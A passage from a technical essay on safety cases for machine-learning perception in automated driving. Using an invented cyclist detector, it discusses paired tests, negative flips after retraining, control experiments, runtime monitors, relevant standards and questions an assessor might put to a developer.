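McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores everyone whom both detectors find and everyone whom both miss. It checks whether the remaining people split evenly between fixed and new misses. With b fixed and c new misses, the statistic is

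(b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic is 40² / 100 = 16 for cyclists and 30² / 150 = 6 for pedestrians. If fixes and new misses were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

A value of 16 would arise by chance about once in 16,000 tests, so the new detector is almost certainly better at finding cyclists than the old one, but this doesn't show that the new images made it better or that poor light was the problem. A value of 6 would arise by chance about once in 70 tests, which is fairly good evidence that the new detector is worse at finding people on foot. The test doesn't show whether the 90 new misses matter, because they could be distant people the car would have had plenty of time to detect later, or people right in front of it.

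The overall statistic of 0.4 is well within the range expected by chance. Someone who saw only this statistic would conclude that the mitigation did almost nothing, even though the result changed for 250 people. The rise in coverage from 60% to 90% doesn't show these changes either.

The new detector's miss rate is 4 percentage points lower than the old one's for cyclists but a third of a point higher for pedestrians. It will therefore miss more people than the old one on routes where fewer than about 7.7% of the people are cyclists.

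### Misses that change without a remedy

Some of the 250 changes would have happened anyway. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would correct the results for 5.2% of the images and make the results for another 5.2% wrong. Yan and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a negative flip.

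To compare networks with different error rates, they divide the rate of negative flips by the rate expected if the two networks' errors were unrelated. This ratio was 0.30 for a smaller classifier that they trained twice on the same data. The ratio may well be different for detectors, but if it also held for the invented detector, retraining on the old data would make it find about 80 pedestrians it had missed and miss about 80 it had found. For cyclists, both numbers would be about 35. By this estimate, the 30 newly missed cyclists are about what retraining alone would produce, but the 70 newly found ones are twice as many as expected.

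McNemar's test doesn't replace several training runs. It treats the changes in detection results as independent from person to person, but one training run can change the results for many similar people in the same direction. For example, a network that happens to learn a weaker feature for dark coats will miss many of the pedestrians who wear them. The test can therefore give a significant result for two detectors trained on identical data.

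Negative flips also occur when the new network is clearly better. Yan and colleagues found them on 3% of images even after replacing AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, with a far more accurate one. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that negative flips are more common when a language model update brings a smaller overall gain. A developer who makes many small releases therefore has particular reason to check every failure class with each release.

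Researchers are still trying to stop model updates from introducing new errors. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), one reason these errors occur is that the margins between neighbouring classes shrink as the number of classes grows, so small shifts in a boundary can make correct predictions wrong. If the developer separated "cyclist" from "person" to address the missed cyclists, the new class might help with cyclists but cause new confusion about people pushing bicycles.

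Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by adding a term to the loss that penalises the new network for departing from the old network's output, with a larger penalty on training images that the old network classified correctly. In their test, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. The method could help a detector keep detecting people on foot while it learns about cyclists. In an experiment about causes, however, engineers would have to train the comparison detectors with it too. Otherwise they could not tell whether the images or the changed loss made the difference.

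### Cyclists compared with random images

The most important comparison is with detectors trained on as many additional images chosen at random. Suppose engineers train five detectors on each of three data sets, with the same number of training steps throughout, and get these averages:

| Training data | Coverage of the ODD | Missed cyclists | Missed on foot | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 130 | 270 | 400 |
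| Original and 5,000 random images | 64% | 115 | 255 | 370 |
| Original and 5,000 images of cyclists | 90% | 90 | 300 | 390 |

The number of missed cyclists fell by 40, but it would have fallen by 15 with 5,000 random images, so only the other 25 count as evidence that the training set lacked cyclists. If the number varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 6, a difference of 25 between averages of five runs is far too large to be chance. With the cyclist images, the model missed 30 more people on foot than before the images were added, and 45 more than with the random images. The random images led to fewer misses overall, so a developer who looked only at totals would have chosen them.

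Engineers still need a fourth group of detectors, trained with 5,000 images of cyclists in full daylight, to test whether light matters. If these detectors miss about 90 cyclists too, the training set lacked cyclists in general, and recording at dusk was unnecessary.

Engineers can also check which misses the remedy fixed, which requires no further training. Suppose raising the contrast would have let the old detector find 88 of the 130 cyclists it missed, but not the other 42. If the diagnosis is right, the remedy should have fixed a larger share of the 88 than of the 42. If 60 of the 70 fixed misses were among the 88, the remedy fixed 68% of the first group and 24% of the second, which supports the diagnosis. If only 47 were, it fixed just over half of each group, which counts against the diagnosis and suggests that the new images helped for a reason unrelated to contrast.

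### Published tests of retraining

Fahmy and colleagues included a control of this kind when they tested retraining with their heatmap clusters. Their tool selected images that resembled the clustered failures from a pool of new images, and they chose the same number at random from that pool for comparison. They labelled both sets, enlarged them to the same size by repeating images, and retrained ten times with each method. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* repeated the comparison with clusters based on appearance. The table shows the accuracy on the test set.

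| Task | Before retraining | Random images | Heatmap clusters | Appearance clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Points on the face | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

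Images from heatmap clusters produced a gain of 24 points for head position, but random images achieved 22 of those points. Without that comparison, the whole gain could have been credited to the clusters. Random images probably did so well because the pool contained two new face models and the original training set had only six, so almost any image from the pool contained something new to the network. For the eyes, random images achieved about two thirds of the gain. Clusters outperformed random images in every case, by 0.3 to 2.1 points with heatmaps and by 0.5 to 5.3 points with appearance.

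Even these margins may overstate how much the tools help. Both tools clustered failures from the same test set that was later used to measure accuracy, so they selected training images because they resembled the test images, an advantage random selection did not have. The comparison also uses overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the targeted failures became rarer or whether new ones appeared elsewhere. All six networks have old designs, five of them based on AlexNet, and none detects pedestrians.

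*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) came closer to testing the cause. For each cluster of misclassified images, the experiment added 85% of the images to the training set, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. For the ten largest clusters of one small network, retraining fixed 67% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 28% of the images from other clusters. For a second network, ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%.

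The gap of 39 points shows that images in a cluster tend to respond to the same remedy. The 28% is harder to interpret because, by design, the old network was wrong on every image in these clusters, so any change could only help. The two classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared had an error rate of 21.7%, and a fresh start fixed 5.2% of all images, or about 24% of the errors. Much of the improvement on other clusters could therefore be chance. Retraining on the original data alone would have shown how much. The experiment also doesn't count images that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

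*DeepRepair* (2020) is a good example of how to test a repair on other failure classes. It repaired networks for one failure pattern at a time and tested each repaired network on the other patterns in a set of 15. Repairs based on clusters usually did better on the other patterns than repairs without clustering.

### Metrics that improve because someone optimised them

The data team recorded images to fill gaps in coverage of the ODD, which raised coverage from 60% to 90%. Coverage would have risen whether or not those gaps caused the misses, so the rise is not evidence about the cause.

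In the table of the three data sets, random images raised coverage by 4 points and prevented 15 cyclist misses, while images of cyclists raised it by 30 points and prevented 40. If the images helped only by raising coverage, and each point helped equally, 4 points would have prevented only about five misses. Either the random images also helped in some other way, or the first few points of coverage prevented many more misses per point than the rest.

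Robustness training has the same problem in a stronger form. In adversarial training, a program generates small changes to images that fool the network, then trains the network on the changed images. If engineers test the network with the same attack they used in training, the metric will almost certainly improve. That improvement is little evidence that the network can handle dusk, dirt on the lens or even other attacks. For the missed cyclists, engineers should compare the miss rate at dusk with and without adversarial training, using the same number of training steps. They should also measure robustness to at least one disturbance absent from training.

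An average can also hide losses here. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, which are inputs on which the old model withstood an attack but the new one doesn't. For example, suppose the old detector finds 700 of 1,000 cyclists after an attack and the new one finds 740. If the new detector finds 100 cyclists that the old one missed but loses 60 others, engineers need to identify those 60.

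One safeguard is to hide a second measure of the same property from the team that applies the remedy. For example, if the team plans its recordings by light, weather and road type, an assessor could measure coverage by street, type of bicycle and clothing. If coverage rises by 30 points on the team's measure but stays the same on the assessor's, the new images are probably less varied than the team's measure indicates.

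### Fixes that hide the symptom

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would restore the box around the cyclist at dusk, which scored 0.40, but the network would be no better at recognising cyclists in poor light. In a slightly darker scene the score might be 0.33, and the detector would miss the cyclist again.

Engineers can recognise such a fix by repeating the counterfactual test that identified the cause. Suppose that, before any fix, reducing the contrast by a third lowered cyclists' scores by 0.15 on average. Changing the threshold leaves this drop at 0.15, because the network is the same. If retraining has reduced the drop to 0.05, the network depends less on contrast, and it should also miss fewer cyclists in scenes darker than those in the test set. Engineers can't distinguish the two remedies by the miss rate alone, since both might reduce it to 9%.

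Other fixes are harder to classify. A program that brightens dark images before they reach the detector removes the triggering condition but leaves the insufficiency in place. It may work well until the program fails or an image has low contrast for another reason, such as fog. Retraining can also hide a symptom if the new images share an accidental feature. For example, if every cyclist in them wears a reflective vest, the network may learn to detect vests and miss other cyclists as often as before.

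A fix that hides the symptom can still be useful. Most safety measures in a car stop the effects of failures without removing their causes. But the developer should say that the fix leaves the insufficiency in place, because another triggering condition may expose it.

### Diagnostic coverage for each failure class

Runtime monitors stop effects in this way. A monitor checks the detector while the car drives and raises an alarm when it suspects a failure. Burton sets a target for the diagnostic coverage of each failure class k:

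OT_k ≥ DC_k

Here OT_k is the share of failures of class k that the runtime measures catch, and DC_k is the share they need to catch for the whole system to be acceptably safe. He adds that some classes, such as missed objects, may have no effective runtime measure, in which case the design has to prevent more of these failures.

Suppose a monitor for the original detector catches 90% of the misses of people on foot and half of the missed cyclists.

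| Group | Misses | Caught | Diagnostic coverage | Left over | Remaining miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 270 | 243 | 90% | 27 | 0.3% |
| Cyclists | 130 | 65 | 50% | 65 | 6.5% |
| All | 400 | 308 | 77% | 92 | 0.92% |

The overall figure of 77% averages two groups with very different results. Cyclists are a tenth of the people in the test set but account for 65 of the 92 uncaught misses, or 71%. The detector alone was about four times as likely to miss a cyclist as a person on foot, and with the monitor added, an uncaught miss is almost 22 times as likely for a cyclist. The monitor reduces uncaught misses for both groups, but it catches a smaller share of the misses involving cyclists, the group the detector already misses more often.

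The overall figure also depends on the share of cyclists in the traffic. In a city where 30% of the people are cyclists, the same monitor would catch only 64% of all misses, although its coverage of each class would be the same. A developer could raise the figure by testing on routes with few cyclists.

Coverage measured on the old detector doesn't apply to the retrained one either. Suppose 50 of the 70 cyclist misses that retraining fixed were among the 65 that the monitor already caught. The monitor then catches only 15 of the 60 old misses that remain. If it also catches half of the 30 new ones, it catches 30 of 90, and its coverage of cyclists falls from 50% to 33%. Retraining reduces the detector's misses by 40, but uncaught misses fall by only five, from 65 to 60, because the monitor already caught most of the misses that retraining fixed.

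### False alarms and the time to react

A monitor that raises an alarm in every frame has perfect coverage but makes the car unusable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, therefore uses three measures. Safety gain is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the proportion of them that it accepts, and availability cost is the proportion of safe images that it rejects. An image counts as dangerous if the detector missed any object in it or reported one that wasn't there.

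Counting whole images is practical if the system has to accept or reject each image as a whole, but it is too coarse for street scenes. An image with a missed cyclist and a harmless false box on a hedge counts as one dangerous image, and a monitor that reacts only to the hedge is counted as having caught it. A car developer needs to know how many missed cyclists the monitor caught and how often it raised an alarm when no one had been missed.

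The alarm must also come early enough for the car to respond. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, which remembers objects from earlier frames, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. An alarm after the thirteenth miss would count as a success if engineers measured only detection, but the car could do almost nothing in the time left. Engineers should therefore count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes early enough.

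Responding to a monitor's alarm may be harder than raising it. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) found that most studies of monitors don't examine what the system should do after an alarm. Handing control to a human driver is dangerous if the situation requires a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be dangerous on a motorway. They also cite evidence that tests on recorded data give more optimistic results than tests in simulation, which revealed safety violations that the recorded data had not. A diagnostic coverage of 90% on recorded images is therefore closer to an upper limit on the monitor's benefit than to an estimate of it.

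For missed objects, Ferreira and colleagues describe methods that compare the detector with another source, such as a second camera or lidar, which can reveal an object even if the detector drew no box. Another method looks for flicker, since a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing between frames. This method can reveal a missed cyclist only if the detector finds the cyclist in other frames.

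### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Many monitors detect out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, on the assumption that the network fails on them. But a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch.

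In one example, a classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of brightened versions. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 of each and rejects all the brightened images and none of the ordinary ones. It catches 196 errors but discards 804 correct results, and it misses all 63 errors on ordinary images. This monitor would get a perfect score on a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although it misses about a quarter of the errors and about four in five of its alarms are false.

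Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on two types of network, with 27 sets of unfamiliar images that included new kinds of object, disturbances and attacks. They concluded that a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images well can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on this task doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors. They also point out that the inputs a network gets right are specific to that network. Even an ideal monitor would have to behave differently after the network is retrained, so developers need to test the monitor again with every release. Monitors worked better when their developers left out the training images that the network misclassified.

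These classifiers are old, but newer work has not fixed the approach. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that many monitors don't measure unfamiliarity properly. Some use an uncertain prediction as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, and others use unusual features. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Mistaking uncertainty for unfamiliarity may do little harm in a safety monitor, because uncertainty about a familiar image is also a reason for caution. A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong with high confidence is more dangerous, and neither kind of monitor can be expected to detect it.

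Two papers from 2026 train monitors directly on failures. One of them, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trains its monitor with labels that indicate whether the detector missed a person. The monitor also uses a large, general-purpose model to assess the image separately. This is meant to catch failures in which the detector's own features look normal, which monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs handle worst.

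*TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar detector by tracking summary statistics of its activations over several frames. Its main comparison is with a monitor that sees only one frame but is otherwise the same, so any difference in performance must come from the additional frames. The multi-frame monitor was better at recognising missed objects in tests with three random seeds on the same scenes. The evaluation also reports false alarms at a range of detection rates, so a developer can see how many more to expect for each additional miss the monitor catches. Before using such a monitor for the missed cyclists, the developer would need the same figures for cyclists alone, measured on the retrained detector.

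## How an assessor weighs the two kinds of evidence

After retraining, the developer of the invented detector wants to release the new version, and has a measured miss rate, a few explained failures, several indirect metrics and a monitor. The safety case has to connect all of this to a claim about future journeys. An assessor's job is to find where that connection is weak.

### Four categories of evidence

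Burton sorts the evidence into four categories. The right-hand column fills them in for the cyclists.

| Category | What it covers | Evidence for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Failure rate | Direct measurement on a sample of inputs | 90 of 1,000 cyclists missed |
| 2. Insufficiencies | Distribution of errors, triggering conditions, robustness | With a third less contrast, the detector loses 30% of the cyclists it had found |
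| 3. Measures during operation | Monitors, redundant sensors, plausibility checks, lower speed in bad weather | The monitor catches half of the missed cyclists |
| 4. Measures during design | Limits on the ODD, choice of architecture, criteria for training data | 5,000 new images raise coverage of the ODD from 60% to 90% |

Indirect metrics supply most of the evidence in categories 2 and 4. Explanations of single failures have no category of their own. Burton treats them as part of the analysis developers use to decide which weakness to measure and what to change in the design. He does place heatmaps and similar methods in category 2, but warns that they may not measure anything that leads to errors, and considers them useful mainly for supporting other analyses.

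Together, the categories require that, for every relevant property k, the measured value E_k reaches its target VT_k and the measures during operation reach the required diagnostic coverage (OT_k ≥ DC_k). The targets depend on one another. For example, if later processing removes most false boxes, the developer can accept more of them from the detector and tune it to miss fewer people.

Each number in the table above is correct, but the table mixes results from two detectors, a mistake that an assessor should look for. The 90 missed cyclists and the new coverage belong to the retrained detector, while the contrast test and the monitor's 50% come from the old one. A developer who combines them will report that 45 cyclists remain undetected. The true figure is 60, because the monitor catches a smaller share of the retrained detector's misses.

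For Category 1, Burton wants test inputs that both represent the ODD and are good at revealing failures, but one test set rarely does both. Suppose engineers add 1,000 cyclists at dusk to the original test set of 10,000 people, and the old detector misses 200 of them. The overall miss rate rises from 4% to 5.5%, but the new figure doesn't describe real traffic. It is better to keep a random set for estimating the rate and a targeted set for finding faults, and to report the results separately.

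If the evidence isn't convincing, the developer goes back to the design and repeats the cycle. Burton expects that for many applications, developers won't be able to make a convincing argument unless they also demand less of the system. For the hypothetical detector, that could mean keeping the cars off unlit roads after sunset.

### Four questions about each piece of evidence

In 2019, Burton and colleagues marked six points at which a typical safety argument for a trained model needs further support. They concern the assumptions about the ODD, the performance requirements, the training process, the training data, the test data and the evidence that comes from testing. For the last two points, their paper leads to four questions:

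1. *Fault discovery.* Could this evidence reveal the faults that would break the requirement?
2. *Relevance.* Is there a demonstrable correlation between the measured value and the required performance?
3. *Representativeness.* Does the sample represent the conditions in which the system will work?
4. *Extrapolation.* Do the results hold for the whole input domain, even if some causes of failure are unknown?

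An ordinary test set does only moderately well. Burton and colleagues point out that it can hide a systematic weakness, such as the focus on the lower body that they looked for in their feature-map experiment. It probably also shares the training data's biases. If the data team never recorded on unlit lanes, both sets lack footage of them.

One causal finding in the running example is that low contrast made the detector miss the cyclist at dusk, since a brighter version of the image raised the score from 0.40 to 0.52. This kind of evidence is excellent for discovering a single fault but useless for discovering the rest. It revealed a weakness that the overall miss rate did not, but only because someone noticed this miss and chose to investigate it. The finding is highly relevant because the requirement is about missed cyclists, although an assessor should check that it doesn't tolerate a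 miss this short.

The sample is a single image that engineers selected because the detector failed on it, so it is not representative. The later test partly corrects this by using 30 randomly chosen misses, 24 of which disappeared with more contrast. It supports a claim about small cyclists whom the old detector missed in this test set. Extending that claim to the retrained network, another camera or another city would need new tests. Explaining more failures also doesn't put a limit on the causes nobody has found.

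The share of dusk images among the training images of cyclists is a suitable indirect metric for comparison. Engineers can calculate it without running the detector, so it can reveal a gap in the data but not a fault in the network. Its relevance depends entirely on the experiment with 12 detectors, which supported the metric only up to a share of about 2%. If the share rose from 1% to 4%, the developer could therefore claim credit for the rise to about 2% but not for the rest.

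The metric is representative in that it covers the whole training set and so has no sampling error, but "dusk" may refer to lit streets in the data and unlit ones in the ODD. The extrapolation is again weak, because the experiment tested one architecture on one kind of road user, and the link between the share and the misses could differ for the next release.

The causal finding is the most relevant evidence but the least representative. The metric covers far more data, though its relevance needs outside support. The two can strengthen each other because the counterfactual tests give a reason to expect that more dusk images will help, and results from the 12 detectors show how much they do. But an assessor should check whether the two share any assumptions or data before counting them as separate evidence. If both depend on images from a prototype camera, and the production camera adjusts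 its exposure differently at dusk, both could fail for the same reason.

### What standards and guidance require

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is built around causes. It proposes a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from and derives safety requirements and countermeasures from that model. It has clauses on the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, categories of evidence, and safety analysis that starts from test results.

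The ISO specification doesn't set how much of this is enough. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore offers principles, and each project has to make its own argument from them. It also doesn't cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. An assessor can use it to check whether a developer has considered root causes at all, but must still judge whether the explanations are good enough.

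In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared nine standards, reports and laws with the five weaknesses that Sämann and colleagues had listed. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning, but conclude that even the nine combined don't fully cover the weaknesses. Their own risk analysis treats a lack of explainability as a hazard because failure modes stay hidden when nobody can debug the model. The resulting safety goal requires that people can monitor and trace perception failures. Even a detector that rarely fails could violate this goal. Pavlitska and colleagues concede that the lack of explainability is not directly hazardous, so the goal is better understood as a condition for trusting the rest of the evidence.

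ISO has begun to replace the 2024 specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for a full international standard in several parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Two technical reports have also been in preparation since June 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* covers how to choose measurements, and its *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* should show how to follow the 2024 text in practice. All four documents are at an early stage, so for now developers have to work from the 2024 specification.

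Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which is not limited to cars. It combines patterns for safety arguments with a process that runs from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. For the verification stage, University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios, from tests or from static analysis of the trained algorithm. The test data must cover enough of those scenarios and be separate from the training data. In principle, a developer could meet the objective of showing that the model satisfies its safety requirements without explaining any failures. In practice, though, explaining failures is one of the few ways to find out whether the list of scenarios is incomplete.

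The aviation rules are also still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA also publishes technical guidance in a concept paper. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and the proposed Issue 03 adds higher automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as proposed, and described its approach as human-centred, risk-based and covering the whole life cycle. Because the final requirements may be stricter than today's drafts, a developer who certifies an aircraft system over several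 years should keep enough data to trace failures later.

### How much causal understanding a safety case needs

Some safety engineers hold that explaining single decisions after the fact cannot support a general claim of safety. Their argument is strong, because the explanation of one accident concerns a single image, while a safety case concerns millions of future ones. An investigator who has fully explained why a detector missed one cyclist still does not know which pedestrians it will miss later. On this view, the developer needs to understand before release how the network behaves over a very large set of test data, including how its performance changes with conditions such as size, light or blur.

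A single case can still refute a general claim, even though it can't establish one. If the developer claims that only occlusion makes the detector lose cyclists, one fully visible cyclist lost at dusk disproves this. Single cases also suggest which conditions to examine, because engineers can't plot performance against a property nobody has thought of. Engineers can also generalise an explanation by testing it on a random sample of failures. The objection therefore counts against a safety case that consists of a few well-told accidents, but not against investigating accidents.

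Others want developers to write down a causal model that includes the environment, the sensors and the network. Burton argues that statistical claims about failure rates are valid only if engineers understand how causes lead to insufficiencies, errors and failures, and he wants standards to refer to such a model. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) also starts from the underlying causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments. It identifies extensions to conventional methods that, in combination, might narrow the gap to ordinary safety-critical systems.

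The best argument for causal models is that conditions change. Engineers can already use separate miss rates for cyclists and pedestrians to predict the overall rate for a city with more cyclists. A causal model also lets them make predictions when conditions interact, such as when dense traffic hides people from two sensors at once.

Critics can object that such a model contains only the causes its builders thought of, and that many of its probabilities are guesses. A precise result from guessed inputs may convince an assessor more than it should. A fair test is to give the assessor the model's prediction for a new city before anyone measures the miss rate there. Without such a test, the model is mostly a useful list of hypotheses.

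A third group would base the case mainly on outcomes in service. Waymo, for example, publishes comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Unlike laboratory evidence, such a record measures actual harm under the true mix of conditions, which developers otherwise have to guess. It also includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads, it is hard to see why an assessor should care whether anyone can explain its feature maps.

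A self-driving fleet can have a very good overall safety record and still have a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose a fleet had 8 serious crashes over 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had 25. Its true crash rate is then very probably below 60% of the human rate. But suppose only one in fifty of the human drivers' crashes would have involved a cyclist at dusk. Human drivers would then be expected to have half a crash of this kind over the same distance, and the fleet had none. Even if the fleet were three times as dangerous to these cyclists as human drivers are, it would have a 22% chance of having no such crash.

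The record also comes late, because a developer can only collect it by exposing people to the risk. It covers only the software that drove those miles, so every major update makes it weaker evidence. Its value also depends on the human benchmark, which has to match the fleet's roads and times of day. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so a comparison of minor crashes can easily mislead in either direction.

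Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. By Waymo's account, its cars hit nobody when they passed stopped school buses in Texas, so a crash rate would not have shown these incidents, yet they led to a recall. Supporters of outcome evidence can rightly answer that a good record should include traffic violations and near misses as well as crashes. But someone then has to decide which events count as warnings of future harm, and this decision depends on a view about causes.

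The further a case's claim goes beyond the service record, the more causal understanding the case probably needs. If the same software keeps driving the same streets, the case can rely mostly on the service record, with investigations of single failures to catch rare weaknesses. If the developer wants to enter a city with three times as many cyclists, or has just retrained the detector, the old record is valid only as far as nothing relevant has changed, and deciding what is relevant requires causal knowledge. Before the first release there is no service record, so the case has to rely entirely on the other evidence.

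### Revising the case after a failure in service

One clause of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation: collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining with renewed validation and approval. How much a new failure should change the argument depends on exactly what the developer claimed.

| Claim in the safety case | Would refute it | Would only lower confidence |
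|---|---|---|
| Low contrast caused this miss | The log shows normal contrast at the moment of the miss | An equally large control edit also brings the box back |
| Low contrast accounts for most missed cyclists | In a new random sample of misses, it accounts for few | One miss with a different cause |
| Retraining made the network less dependent on contrast | Lower contrast reduces cyclists' scores as much as before | Another missed cyclist at dusk |
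| The radar finds every cyclist within 30 metres whom the camera misses | One confirmed cyclist within 30 metres whom both missed | An unexplained late braking near a cyclist |

The control edit in the first row belongs on the right because it removes the evidence for the claim without showing that the claim is false. Low contrast may still have caused the miss, but the developer now needs other evidence to show it. Unlike the other claims, the one in the last row allows no exceptions, so a single counterexample refutes it. Developers sometimes word a claim this strongly because it sounds reassuring, and then have to withdraw it when an exception occurs.

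An assessor's confidence in a claim about a share or rate should fall gradually as contrary cases accumulate. Suppose a developer claims that low contrast accounts for 80% of missed cyclists. The assessor is 90% sure that this is right and thinks the only alternative is 40%. The system then misses a cyclist in service, and a counterfactual test shows that low contrast didn't cause the miss. The probability of such a case is 20% if the developer is right and 60% under the alternative. The odds in the developer's favour therefore fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the assessor's confidence falls from 90% to 75%. A second such case would lower it to 50%, and a third to 25%. A miss that low contrast did cause would instead double the odds in the developer's favour.

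This calculation treats the cases as independent, so three misses of the same cargo bike on the same evening should count as little more than one. Failures that nobody can explain still count toward the failure rate, but they don't support either side of a dispute about causes. If there are many of them, the developer's list of causes is probably incomplete.

When a claim turns out to be wrong, someone has to find everything that depended on it. Suppose a new sample shows that low contrast accounts for only a small part of the missed cyclists. It is still true that the retrained detector missed 40 fewer cyclists than the old one on the test set, because that is a measurement and doesn't depend on the explanation. But the developer no longer has a reason to expect a similar gain elsewhere or a justification for the target for dusk images. Until the true cause is known, a lower speed limit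 or a narrower ODD can limit the risk.

Months without a reported failure are good evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. If a car fails to detect a cyclist but passes two metres away, there is no crash or complaint, so the failure doesn't appear in the statistics. Developers can look for such cases by comparing the camera's detections with the radar or lidar data in a random sample of journeys. This comparison won't reveal a cyclist whom every sensor missed, unless people also watch some of the recordings.

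### Questions for the developer

An assessor with limited time could start with these:

- Which version of the detector produced each number in the safety case? If the answer differs from number to number, the combined result needs a new calculation.
- How did you choose the failures you explained, and how many did you investigate without finding a cause? Ten explanations out of ten attempts mean more than ten out of two hundred.
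- What did you change to test each claimed cause, and what happened when you made an equally large change that should not have mattered?
- What result would have made you give up the explanation, and did you write it down before the test?
- For which metrics did you change the property on purpose and observe the failures, and up to what value did the failures follow?
- After the monitor has done its work, what is the miss rate for the worst failure class you know of? How many groups did you search to find it?
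- Which pieces of evidence depend on the same images, the same labels or the same camera?
- If your explanation of the missed cyclists turned out to be wrong, which claims in the safety case would remain?
- What do you expect the miss rate to be in the next city, and may I have that number before you measure it?
- How would you learn about a cyclist whom the car missed and did not hit?
- Who can take the cars off a road when a finding refutes one of your claims, and how long would it take tonight?
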